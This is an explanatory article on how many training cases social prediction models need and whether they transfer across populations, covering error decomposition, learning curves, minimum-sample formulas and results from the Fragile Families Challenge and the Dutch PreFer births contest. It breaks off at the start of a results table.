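# How many real-world examples social prediction models need, and whether what they learn transfers to other populations

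## What a prediction model learns from, and what can limit it

Social prediction is the use of statistical models to forecast or estimate outcomes in people's lives and in societies, such as whether a woman will have a child within three years, which streets police will make arrests on, how wealthy a village is, or how a country's adults would answer a survey question. People made predictions like these long before computers. Doctors predict how a patient will fare, banks predict which borrowers will repay, and judges predict which defendants will return for trial. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) describes a growing interest in using algorithms trained on large datasets for such tasks.

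Social prediction models learn from records of what people and societies have already done, and nobody can produce more of these records at will. A demographer who needs more births has to wait for them, whereas a programmer who needs more chess games can have a computer play them overnight. It therefore matters how much each additional case improves a model, and at what point more cases stop helping. It also matters whether a pattern from one country or decade holds in another, because the places and years with good records are often not the ones people want predictions for.

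### How a model learns and how researchers score it

Suppose a job centre wants to predict which of its unemployed clients will be in work a year from now. (The centre and its numbers are invented.) It has files on 1,010 former clients. Each file is an example, meaning one observed case with its inputs and its known outcome. The inputs are the model's features, such as age, schooling and months since the last job. The outcome is 1 if the client found work and 0 if not. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions are close to the known outcomes. The trained model is a rule that turns any set of features into a probability. This rule should capture the link between features and outcome, which statisticians write as P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y given features X, or "the relation" for short.

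A close fit to the training files proves little, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. So the centre trains on 1,000 files and keeps the other ten out of training as a holdout set. Ten files can be checked by hand, though real use would require far more. Four of the ten holdout clients found work, the same 40% share as in the training files. The table compares a full model, which uses every feature, with a simple model, which uses only whether the client had a job in the past year. The simple model predicts 0.6 for clients who did and 0.2 for those who did not.

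| Client | Found work | Full model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | yes | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| E | no | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| F | no | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| G | no | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| H | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| I | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| J | no | 0.1 | 0.2 |

R² is the share of squared error that a model removes compared with always predicting the average. If the centre predicted 0.40 for everyone, the squared errors would add up to 2.40. Those of the full model add up to 1.68, so

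R² = 1 − 1.68/2.40 = 0.30.

The simple model's errors add up to 2.00, which gives an R² of 0.17. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that does worse than the baseline would score below 0. The baseline here is the average of the training cases, as in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a model can do worse than this baseline on cases outside its training data.

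For yes-or-no predictions, many researchers use the F1 score instead. Suppose the centre counts any prediction above 0.5 as a "yes". The full model then predicts "yes" for A, B and E. Two of these three found work, so its precision is 0.67. Four people found work in total, so its recall is 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57. The simple model predicts "yes" for five people and is right about three of them, so its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 0.67. The simple model therefore has the higher F1 despite its lower R². This reversal is due entirely to the cutoff, because at 0.35 the full model would predict "yes" for the same five people and the two F1 scores would be equal. An F1 score depends on the cutoff as well as the model. It also changes with how common the outcome is, and it cannot be converted into an R².

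Cantrell and colleagues define skill as the R² of a complex model minus that of a very simple model on the same task, which makes it 0.13 at the job centre. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecast is skilful only if it beats a rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". Measured skill depends heavily on the choice of simple model. In a survey that follows American children from birth, the best of thousands of models predicted height at age 15 with an R² of 0.62, while a regression on the child's sex alone reached 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 to the regression raised its R² to 0.62 too, which left the complex model with almost no skill.

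When researchers train many models and report the best one, its score on the holdout set tends to overstate how well it predicts. Some models do well on that set by luck, and the top scorer is likely to be one of them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Cantrell and colleagues avoid it with nested cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, split four of those again to choose the best model, and score that model on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been used once for scoring. This leaves fewer cases for training, which matters most when cases are already scarce.

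### Error that more cases remove, and error that they leave

A job centre with ten million files would still make mistakes. Lundberg and colleagues explain why with a standard decomposition. Take all people who share the same values on every feature. A model cannot tell them apart, so it must give them all the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome of the group. A prediction can then go wrong because the person differs from the group's average, or because the model has the group's average wrong. In symbols, with f(X) for the model's prediction,

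E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²].

The term E[Var(Y|X)] is the irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. The other term is the learning error, the squared distance between the predictions and the true average outcome for each group of identical-looking people.

In an invented example, the only feature divides clients into two equal halves, with true chances of finding work of 0.5 and 0.3. Always predicting 0.4 gives an expected squared error of 0.24. A model that predicts both chances exactly still has an error of 0.23, all of it irreducible, and an R² of 0.04. If a model trained on few files predicts 0.6 instead of 0.5 for the first half, this adds a learning error of 0.005 and cuts R² in half. When features are only weakly related to the outcome, even the best possible model improves little on predicting the average, and small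 learning errors remove much of that improvement.

A gap of twenty percentage points between groups is large by the standards of social policy, so groups can differ substantially even when R² is low. Real data on length of life show the same pattern. According to N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, a general-audience article on demographic research, social groups differ by roughly three years in age at death, while ages at death within any one group spread over more than 25 years. Education and income therefore help describe the population, but they hardly help predict when a given person will die.

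Interviews suggest several reasons why children who look alike in survey data can have different outcomes. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same American survey, choosing many of them because the best available model had been badly wrong about the child's school grades. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. During the term covered by his report, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it. The model used data only up to age 9, and this happened years later, so no survey at age 9 could have recorded it. Other cases involved things a survey could have recorded but didn't, such as a neighbour who got a girl ready for school, or answers too coarse to distinguish a cool relationship with a mother from a violent one. The interviewers heard these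 explanations after the outcomes were known, and what explains one child's grades may not help predict grades across thousands of children. Still, the distinction matters for anyone planning to collect data, because better questionnaires can record circumstances like the neighbour's help but not events that happen after the survey.

Adding cases lowers the learning error but doesn't change the irreducible error. Adding features can lower the irreducible error and cannot raise it, but it may raise the learning error because the number of distinct groups grows rapidly. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a modest model with 1,000 features, any two of which may interact, has 500,500 quantities to estimate, while longitudinal surveys usually have a few thousand people. Adding questions to a survey can therefore make predictions worse unless the sample also grows or researchers know in advance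 which features matter.

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) argue that calling error "irreducible" is misleading because the error that remains depends on the information available. They reserve "aleatoric" for randomness that no future science could remove, and divide the rest into parts that research can work on: errors in measuring the outcome, errors or gaps in the features, and the difference between the fitted model and the true function. Nobody can observe how much of today's remaining error is aleatoric, so nobody can say that an outcome is inherently unpredictable. Predictability also depends on how the outcome is defined. For example, whether someone will have a child is easier to predict than when.

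The two papers disagree less than the dispute suggests. Lundberg and colleagues state that irreducible error depends on the features and the outcome, and that changing the task can lower it. Yan and Rahal add a warning against concluding that an outcome is hard to predict in general because it is hard to predict with these data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper about what benchmark scores can establish, likewise argues that low scores on life outcomes support the claim that accuracy is low with the data typically available, but not the claim that the outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

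Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate a ceiling on prediction in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*. They studied how many times Twitter users pass on a message, a case with about as much data as any. Their best model used the past success of the user and even of identical content, yet explained less than half of the variance. They then simulated the spread of messages through an artificial network, where the modeller can know everything in advance. Predictions there could be much better, but only with perfect knowledge of messages that were all equally appealing. Small errors in estimating a message's appeal, or slight differences in appeal between messages, sharply lowered the ceiling. They conclude that real ceilings are probably close to what their model achieved. That argument depends heavily on the simulation, and holds only as far as the artificial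 network resembles Twitter. The paper also illustrates Yan and Rahal's point. Studies that "peek", by observing how a message spreads at first and predicting the rest, do far better than studies that predict before anyone has passed it on. The remaining error is smaller for the same messages because the features now include the early spread.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots accuracy or error against the number of training examples. A simple formula describes many such curves quite well:

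error(n) = c + a·n^(−b).

n is the number of examples, and c is the error that would remain with infinitely many. The rest of the error, a·n^(−b), is the learning error, and b sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. If error is measured as a share of the outcome's variance, R² is 1 minus the error.

As an invented example, if c = 0.80, b = 0.5 and the error at 1,000 cases is 0.90, the learning error is 0.10. Four times as many cases would halve it to 0.05, and a hundred times as many would cut it to 0.01.

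| Training cases | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| without limit | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The 3,000 cases between the first two rows raise R² by 0.05. The next 96,000 raise it by 0.04, and all the people who will ever live could add no more than another 0.01. Only a change in the features or the outcome would lift the ceiling of 0.20. (A better learning method could change a and b, and c too if the old method could not represent the true relation.)

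The best evidence that real curves have this shape comes from medicine, where datasets are large and outcomes are clear. John, Kors and colleagues (2020), in *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?*, trained 17,248 models on American insurance records to predict health outcomes such as stroke within a year, and fitted 227 curves of this form. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. At every sample size they checked, the median difference between the fitted and actual curves was less than 0.001. Many of the curves had flattened, but some had not. In the median problem, accepting a loss of 0.02 in AUROC would have let a researcher discard 78.5% of the data, while accepting a loss of only 0.001 would have allowed 9.5%. In social data, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich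 survey and full-population register* (2026) reports the same flattening at around 1,000 cases for a survey and 100,000 for a population register.

John and colleagues also found that learning speed was more closely related to the number of outcome events than to the number of patients. A dataset of 100,000 people with an outcome that affects 1% of them contains 1,000 events, so its effective size for learning is closer to that of a balanced sample of a few thousand people than to 100,000.

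In *Sample size determination via learning-type curves*, Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2023) used breast-cancer data to test whether a curve fitted to a small pilot sample can predict how well a model would perform with a large one. They warn that such extrapolation is unstable. For example, a rival to the invented curve from the table, with c = 0.70 and b = 0.27, can pass through exactly the same errors at 500 and 1,000 cases. At 4,000 cases the two curves differ by only about 0.01 of R², less than the noise in most studies. But one levels off at an R² of 0.20 and the other at 0.30, and at 100,000 cases they reach 0.19 and 0.24. Dayimu and colleagues propose taking the rate of learning from a larger, related dataset and estimating only the ceiling from the small one. This works if the two datasets have curves of similar shape, which is very hard to check with the small dataset.

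### The smallest sample that makes sense

Medical statisticians have a more direct answer to the question of how many cases a model needs. Riley and colleagues, a group around the University of Birmingham, worked out minimum sizes for prediction models, and the best-known of their formulas is

n = p / ((S − 1)·ln(1 − R²/S)).

Here, p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and S is set by how much overfitting is acceptable. An overfitted model gives predictions that are too extreme, such as 5% and 60% where the true risks are 10% and 50%. S is the factor by which the fitted effects would have to be multiplied to correct this, so S = 0.9 allows for a shrinkage of 10%. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is the Cox-Snell version, which is based on the likelihood of the data instead of squared error and has a maximum below 1.

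With p = 20 and S = 0.9, the formula gives about 1,700 cases if the expected R² is 0.10 and about 3,500 if it is 0.05. For small R², the required sample is approximately 9p/R², so it grows in proportion to the number of quantities the model estimates and doubles when R² halves. Weakly predictable outcomes, which are typical in social life, therefore need large samples just to limit overfitting. Rare outcomes need even more cases. If 1% of people have the outcome, the Cox-Snell R² cannot exceed about 0.11, and a model that reaches 15% of that maximum needs about 11,000 people to estimate 20 quantities.

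Following the formula keeps a model's predictions from being much too extreme, but it doesn't ensure that they are accurate. For example, a model trained on 3,500 cases meets the standard with an R² of only 0.05.

Another weakness of the formula is that researchers must enter the R² before they have any data. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development of*, show what happens when that guess is wrong. They used the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients in Boston, 17.3% of whom developed a kidney injury, and simulated recruiting them 100 at a time for a model with six predictors. An earlier study had suggested that such a model would have a C-statistic (the same quantity as AUROC) of 0.78, and on that basis the minimum under Riley's criteria was 342 patients. The actual C-statistic was 0.67. The team refitted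 the model after every 100 patients and used resampling to measure overfitting, which did not fall to the accepted level until the sample reached 1,100 patients.

Even then, another sample of the same size could have given the same patient a noticeably different risk. At 1,000 patients, the 95% uncertainty interval around a person's risk was 12 percentage points wide on average, and meeting the team's limits on this variation required about 1,800. The sufficient number for this one dataset was therefore 342, 1,100 or 1,800, depending on the guess and on the definition of "sufficient". The team chose the thresholds itself, and the example covers one hospital and variants of a single method, logistic regression, though nothing in it suggests that the ordering would reverse elsewhere. Using the full dataset of 20,413 patients made the model's risk estimates trustworthy, but the model was still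 not good at distinguishing patients who had the outcome from those who didn't (its C-statistic was 0.67).

### Data limits and computing limits

In the development of large language models, accuracy has improved fairly predictably as developers spent more on computing. Whether the same holds for social prediction depends on which quantity is in short supply. Researchers on language models often describe the loss, their measure of prediction error, by the formula

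loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the size of the model (the number of adjustable numbers inside it) and D is the number of training examples. A, B, α and β are constants that they fit to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with an endless model and endless data, and it plays the part of c in the learning curve. The other two terms split the learning error into a piece due to a model that is too small and a piece due to too few examples. If N grows without limit, the formula turns into the learning curve of the previous pages of mathematics: E, plus a term that shrinks with the number of cases.

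More computing power makes it possible to train a larger model (N) and to process more examples (D), if more examples exist. When D is fixed, more computing power cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^β. In a hypothetical case, E is 1.00, the model-size term is 0.10, the data term is 0.30, and both exponents are 0.5, so the loss is 1.40. A model 100 times as large lowers the loss to 1.31, and no increase in model size can bring it below 1.30. Using four times as many examples with the original model lowers it to 1.25.

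Social datasets often have a fixed number of examples, even when more computing is available. Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes, using data on 2,121 families. The work took 959 hours of computing, spread over many machines and completed in about four days. More computing would not have added any families. The study holds another 2,121 families in reserve for a final check. The fixed sample alone does not show that the number of families limits accuracy, because E may be the larger term. Distinguishing between these limits requires a learning curve. If accuracy is still rising at the full sample size, the model has too few examples, but if accuracy has leveled off, the features are more likely to be the limit.

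Computing can help with a fixed D only by bringing in examples from elsewhere. Pretraining does this by training a model on a large general body of data before training it further, or fine-tuning it, on the small set of interest. This approach assumes that the relations in the general data resemble those in the small set, and the formula has no term for cases where they do not.

### When the population changes

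The discussion so far assumes that the holdout cases come from the same population as the training cases. Yan and Rahal state this assumption explicitly for their decomposition. Cantrell and colleagues note that it makes their results look better, since all their families belong to one cohort whose outcomes interviewers recorded at the same time, while an agency using a model has to predict for a later year. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the population a model is used on differs from the one it was trained on, and transfer when someone uses the model on that new population without retraining it. How much harm a shift does depends on which differences there are between the two populations.

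Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the relation between features and outcome stays the same. For example, the job centre might open a branch in a town with older clients, where a 55-year-old with given schooling and experience has the same chances as in the original town. A model that had learned the relation perfectly would still be correct for each client. Real models are approximations and are most accurate where they had many training cases, so a model trained on few clients over 50 may fit a straight line where the true relation is curved. More training cases from clients over 50 correct this, and they can come from the original town.

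Under base-rate shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but people with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do people without it. Suppose 20% of clients find work in the new town instead of 40%. Bayes' rule then corrects every prediction by multiplying its odds by (0.2/0.8)/(0.4/0.6) = 0.375. A prediction of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5, becomes odds of 0.5625, or a probability of 0.36. Although P(Y|X) has changed, a published figure for the new town's overall job-finding rate is enough to correct the predictions.

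Relation shift, which many authors call concept shift, is the troublesome kind. The same features go with different outcomes in the new population, and the size of the difference varies between kinds of people or cannot be inferred from a total. This can happen because laws or customs differ. It can also happen when the causes of the outcome work the same way everywhere, if the data leave out one of those causes.

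Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in every country clients who have a relative with a steady job find work with probability 0.8, and other clients with probability 0.2. The files do not record whether a client has such a relative. Among clients with a certain set of recorded features, 75% have one in the first country and 25% in the second. Their chance of finding work is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 in the first country and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 in the second. A model trained in the first country predicts 0.65 for these clients in the second. Its R² among them is about −0.40, so its predictions are considerably worse than simply using their local average.

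No holdout set from the first country can reveal this problem. The missing cause looks like ordinary irreducible error in that data, where some people with the same features find work and some do not. Another million files from the same country would only make the estimate of 0.65 more precise. If the centre had asked about relatives, the model would have learned 0.8 and 0.2, both figures would have held abroad, and the countries would have differed only in their mix of clients. Like irreducible error, relation shift depends on which features the model has, and a better questionnaire can turn it into the milder covariate shift.

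### Why societies count separately from people

If relations vary between societies, a researcher who wants to predict for a new society also has to learn how they vary. The researcher can't learn this from a single society, no matter how many people live there.

A short calculation puts numbers on this. Let the relation be one number in each society, for instance the effect of a year of schooling on some outcome. Across societies it varies around a common mean with variance τ². A researcher observes K societies with n people in each. Within a society, the estimate of the relation has a sampling error of variance σ²/n, where σ² reflects how much individuals differ. The researcher averages the K estimates and uses the average as the guess for a new society. Each estimate misses the common mean for two reasons, because its society is unusual (τ²) and because its sample is finite (σ²/n), and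 averaging divides the sum by K. The new society then departs from the common mean on its own account, which adds another τ². The expected squared error is

τ² + (τ² + σ²/n)/K.

With the invented values τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 4 it comes out as follows.

| Societies (K) | People in each (n) | People in total | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.060 |
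| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.042 |

A model trained on a thousand people from each of twenty societies transfers better than one trained on a million people from each of two, even though it uses a hundredth as many people. Increasing the sample in each society from a thousand to a million does not change the error to three decimal places. The learning curve for transfer should therefore plot error against the number of societies observed, since a dataset with millions of people may cover very few societies. The same applies to years and events, so a register that covers every resident through one recession contains only one example of a recession.

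The calculation underestimates the true error because it assumes that the observed societies and the new one are random draws from the same pool. Real datasets overrepresent rich countries with good statistics offices, and twenty similar countries provide less information about a different one than the formula assumes.

In another respect, the calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes no data from the new society. With σ² = 4, a sample of 100 people from that society estimates its relation with a squared error of 4/100 = 0.04, slightly lower than the error from the twenty foreign societies, however large their samples. Combining the two sources, weighted by their precision, reduces the error to about 0.021.

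## A few thousand families: the Fragile Families Challenge

The height example and Charles's school grades come from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, an American survey known until 2023 as the Fragile Families study. Its researchers enrolled families in 20 large cities when a child was born, between 1998 and 2000, and deliberately included a large share of unmarried parents. They returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and later the children, gave vocabulary and reading tests, and took notes on the home and the neighbourhood.

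In 2017 the study had data from age 15 that no outside researcher had seen, and its team used it to run a prediction contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. Contestants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, all from the first nine years of the child's life, along with six outcomes from age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, and could check their progress on a small part of it. The rest was the holdout set, and nobody, including the organisers, knew any entry's accuracy on it until the contest closed. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

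Matthew Salganik, a Princeton sociologist, said in an interview with Maffeo and Rudin that he wanted a contest because, if he had tried alone and failed, people could have said he was bad at machine learning or had missed the right technique. Those explanations are much less convincing when 160 teams fail.

Two of the outcomes concerned the child. Grade point average (GPA) was the average of self-reported grades in four subjects on a scale from 1 to 4, and grit was a measure of perseverance based on four questions. Two concerned the household: eviction, and material hardship, which combined 11 questions about problems such as going without food or a doctor. The last two were whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job and whether they had taken part in job training.

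Salganik and colleagues report that the best entries reached an R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.19 means that the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child. The winner's curse inflates even these scores, though the organisers expect the bias to be small.

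The organisers also built a benchmark, a regression with four variables that an expert chose. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate.

R² can make predictions of rare events look worse than they are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* proposes another measure of accuracy for yes-or-no outcomes. It points out that the R² values are hard to compare because 21% of the training families had a layoff and 23% had job training, but only 6% had an eviction. Suppose a model correctly divides families into a tenth with a 22% risk of eviction and the rest with a 4% risk. Its R² is only 0.05, but a housing charity with a limited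 budget could make good use of it.

### Why the teams' errors looked alike

The teams used very different methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the true values. Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. For example, all teams predicted most children's grades fairly well and predicted the same few children's grades badly.

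Much of this pattern follows from low accuracy alone. If a model can explain little, its best predictions stay near the average, so any method will predict poorly for a child with a GPA of 1.2. Entries' predictions can also be closer to each other than to the truth even when the models use different information. If two well-calibrated models each have an R² of 0.19 and use completely unrelated information, the mean squared distance between their predictions is 0.38 of the outcome's variance, while each model's mean squared error is 0.81 of that variance.

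The organisers' attempts to combine entries are better evidence. Averaging the two hypothetical models would raise R² from 0.19 to about 0.29, because each contains information the other lacks. Combining the real entries brought no substantial improvement, which suggests that the teams had all found much the same information, though they had all used data on the same 2,121 families.

### The same survey, 484 outcomes

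The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and others might be easier to predict. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues reported a much broader test using the same survey. They started with all 1,616 variables recorded at age 15, added 43 composite measures, and removed 1,175 that did not suit the purpose, including several hundred questions that interviewers asked only some respondents. This left 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. Each model used at most 50 of the more than 15,000 features available from the first nine years.

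The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Five of the outcomes were also in the Challenge, and the winning score from 2017 is within the 95% confidence interval of the new estimate for all five. An automated procedure therefore did about as well as the best of 160 teams, so its low scores on the other outcomes are probably not due to careless modelling.

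Some outcomes were far more predictable than the median outcome. The table compares the selected model's R² with that of a regression on one feature, which a program picked for its correlation with the outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | Selected model | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
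| Child's weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income in the past year | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Most of these are conditions that change slowly, so a measurement from age 9 helps a lot in predicting age 15. The complex models improved little on the one-feature regression. Their median skill relative to it was 0.01 across all outcomes, and 0.06 even in the most predictable tenth, where the median R² was 0.35. This regression is easier to beat than the Challenge's benchmark, which used four variables chosen by an expert.

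Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Parents were also more predictable when Cantrell and colleagues looked only at questions that were new at age 15, so the gap did not arise only because parents had answered the same questions before, while children were asked about new topics such as dating. Composite measures were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes (a median of 0.06 against 0.02), probably because random errors in single answers partly cancel out.

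All these figures are provisional because they come from half of the sample (2,121 families). After peer review, the team plans to run the final procedure once on the other half and, if the results are similar, again on all 4,242 families.

### What forty families said

The contest and the larger study cannot show what the models missed, so researchers went back to some of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the working paper discussed earlier, reports 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 families in three cities. The interviews were about GPA, and the main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades. The team identified three sources of unpredictability, all of them part of irreducible error.

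Some events that affect outcomes happen after the last measurement. Bella's parents had married soon after her birth and both had steady jobs. Later her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, a presentation by Salganik and Edin (2024), gives her predicted GPA as 3.06 and her actual GPA as 1.50. Charles's term in the basement was the same kind of event, though it passed more quickly.

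Other circumstances existed before age 10, but no question covered them. Lola is the girl whose neighbour got her ready for school. Her mother was involved in illegal activities at the time, and her grandparents let the family use their address so that Lola could attend a better school. The best model predicted a GPA of 3.04 for her, but she reported 3.75.

The survey also recorded some things too coarsely. Children chose one of four answers to describe how close they felt to their mothers, and Hennessey chose the lowest, "not very close". None of the answers could convey that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, or that the two fought physically. Her predicted GPA was 2.71, and her actual GPA was 1.25.

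Learning error arises in the model, so no event in a child's life corresponds to it. Lundberg and colleagues attribute it to having many features, few cases and little expert knowledge about which features matter. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible answers, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The interviews also gave no reason to expect that a few extra questions would solve the problem. One boy's landlord had built him a gym in the basement, and a wealthy family from another state had mentored another child. Asking about every such circumstance would require many more families.

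These stories show that each source of error exists, but not how much of the error it causes, because the team deliberately sought out badly predicted children. Even a single child's error can combine the model's error with the child's difference from the average for children with the same recorded history. Bella's grades were 1.56 points below the prediction of 3.06. If the true average for children with her recorded history was 2.8, the model's error was 0.26 points and the other 1.30 were Bella's difference from that average, but an interview cannot reveal what the average was.

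### Too few families or a low ceiling

The Challenge gave contestants about six times as many variables as training families. Accuracy could be low because these variables contain little information about life at 15, or because they contain a lot of information that nobody can extract from 2,121 families. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that he doubted another 13,000 variables would make a big difference, but he was less sure about more families, saying, "if we had a million times more families, who knows?"

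The usual reply to this objection is that more families would hardly improve the benchmark. It is a regression on four variables with perhaps ten quantities to estimate, so with 2,121 families, chance variation in the sample lowers its R² by only about 10/2,121, or 0.005. Thousands of further variables raised accuracy only slightly above the benchmark, so they seem to contain little information that the four variables do not.

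This reply is incomplete because adding variables lowers irreducible error but raises learning error, and the two changes can nearly cancel out. The table shows two invented situations that would look the same in the contest, with errors given as shares of the outcome's variance.

| | Four variables | All variables, low ceiling | All variables, too few families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
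| Learning error | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.285 |
| R² | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the middle column, a million more families would add 0.01 to R². In the last column, they could add almost 0.29.

Whether the last column is realistic depends on how thinly the information is spread. Suppose the other variables could explain another 30% of the variance, divided equally among 10,000 unrelated variables. Each then explains 0.003%, which is a correlation of about 0.005 with the outcome. In a sample of 2,121 families, variables that have nothing to do with the outcome typically show correlations of about 0.02 by chance, so the real effects are lost among the accidental ones. With s for the share of variance that each variable explains and n for the number of families, the best possible linear method recovers a fraction of roughly

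s / (s + 1/n)

of the hidden information. For 2,121 families this is 6%, or a gain in R² of about 0.02, which is the kind of small improvement over the benchmark that the Challenge found. For 100,000 families it is 75%, or a gain of more than 0.22.

If the same information were divided among 1,000 variables instead, 2,121 families would be enough to raise R² by about 0.12, and some team would probably have noticed. The benchmark's success is therefore good evidence that the teams did not all overlook a modest number of useful variables, but only weak evidence against a very large number of variables that each help very little. Survey answers overlap a great deal, so 10,000 unrelated variables is an extreme assumption. But the effect of one variable may depend on another, and 12,942 variables form about 84 million pairs.

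The results of Cantrell and colleagues contain direct signs of learning error, though they do not show how high the ceiling is. A model that knew the true average for every group could not do worse than predicting the overall average, so a true R² below zero can only come from learning error. The median R² was −0.03 among outcomes that interviewers recorded during home visits. The survey could afford these visits for only some families, so at most 500 cases were available, and Cantrell and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered the scores. For 31% of all outcomes, the selected model also did worse than the one-feature regression, even though that regression was among the candidates. With so few families, the procedure could not reliably pick the best candidate.

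A direct estimate of the ceiling would settle the matter, and *As good as it gets* (Anderson and Bjarnadottir, 2024) proposes one that needs no prediction model. The method finds cases with nearly the same features, requires that they receive nearly the same prediction, and calculates the smallest error possible under this rule. If two near-identical students end up with very different salaries, no model could have predicted both correctly. The method worked well in simulations with 3 to 12 features, but with 12,942 features, hardly any two families are alike. If no pair counts as similar, the rule doesn't constrain the predictions, and the smallest possible error comes out as zero regardless of the real ceiling.

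The planned run on all 4,242 families will help somewhat in showing whether the number of families limits prediction. In the example with 10,000 weak variables, doubling the sample would raise R² by less than 0.02. The 95% intervals for the better-predicted outcomes extend about 0.04 or more on either side, so a gain of this size would be too small to detect in any single outcome. The median across 484 outcomes might show it, but results at only two sample sizes can't show where R² levels off. A better learning method might also predict more accurately from the same families. Cantrell and colleagues used only established methods, and they leave open how well TabPFN, a model pretrained on many different kinds of tables, would do. To find out whether sample size is the limit, researchers need an outcome recorded for far more people, such as births in the Dutch population registers.

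## A whole population: predicting births in the Netherlands

The Dutch state keeps records on every resident, and in 2024 researchers used them to test whether a shortage of cases explains why life outcomes are so hard to predict. They ran a contest called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), and *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Contestants used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, biological or adopted, between 2021 and 2023. Births suit such a test because official records of them contain few errors and researchers in reproductive medicine have estimated how much chance is involved.

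Contestants worked on the same task with two datasets. One comes from Dutch registers, which cover about 5.9 million people in the age range. The registers include incomes, jobs, education, benefits, housing and marriages, and link each person to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. Many of the records go back to the mid-1990s. The other dataset comes from the LISS panel, a long-running survey of a random sample of Dutch households, and has more than 30,000 variables on subjects such as health, values, relationships and plans for children. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which set out the design, describes the survey as "wide" and the registers as "long".

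The organisers kept 30% of households as a holdout set. This left about 4 million people in the registers for training. The survey was far smaller because about 10% of the panel leaves each year. Of 6,877 members in the age range, only 1,382 had a known outcome, with 987 in the training set and 395 in the holdout set. About 210 of the 987 had a new child. For the survey, 41 teams submitted 69 valid models, and 12 teams later submitted 11 for the registers.

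### The scores and the baselines

A team called Stork Oracle won both parts with gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The team's F1 score was 0.59 for the registers and 0.76 for the survey. The organisers compared the winning models with two simple baselines. The demographic baseline used age, gender, partnership, education, whether the person had children and the age of the youngest. The intentions baseline, available only for the survey, used a single variable on whether and when respondents hoped to have a child.

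| Model | Data | F1 | R² | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | registers | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
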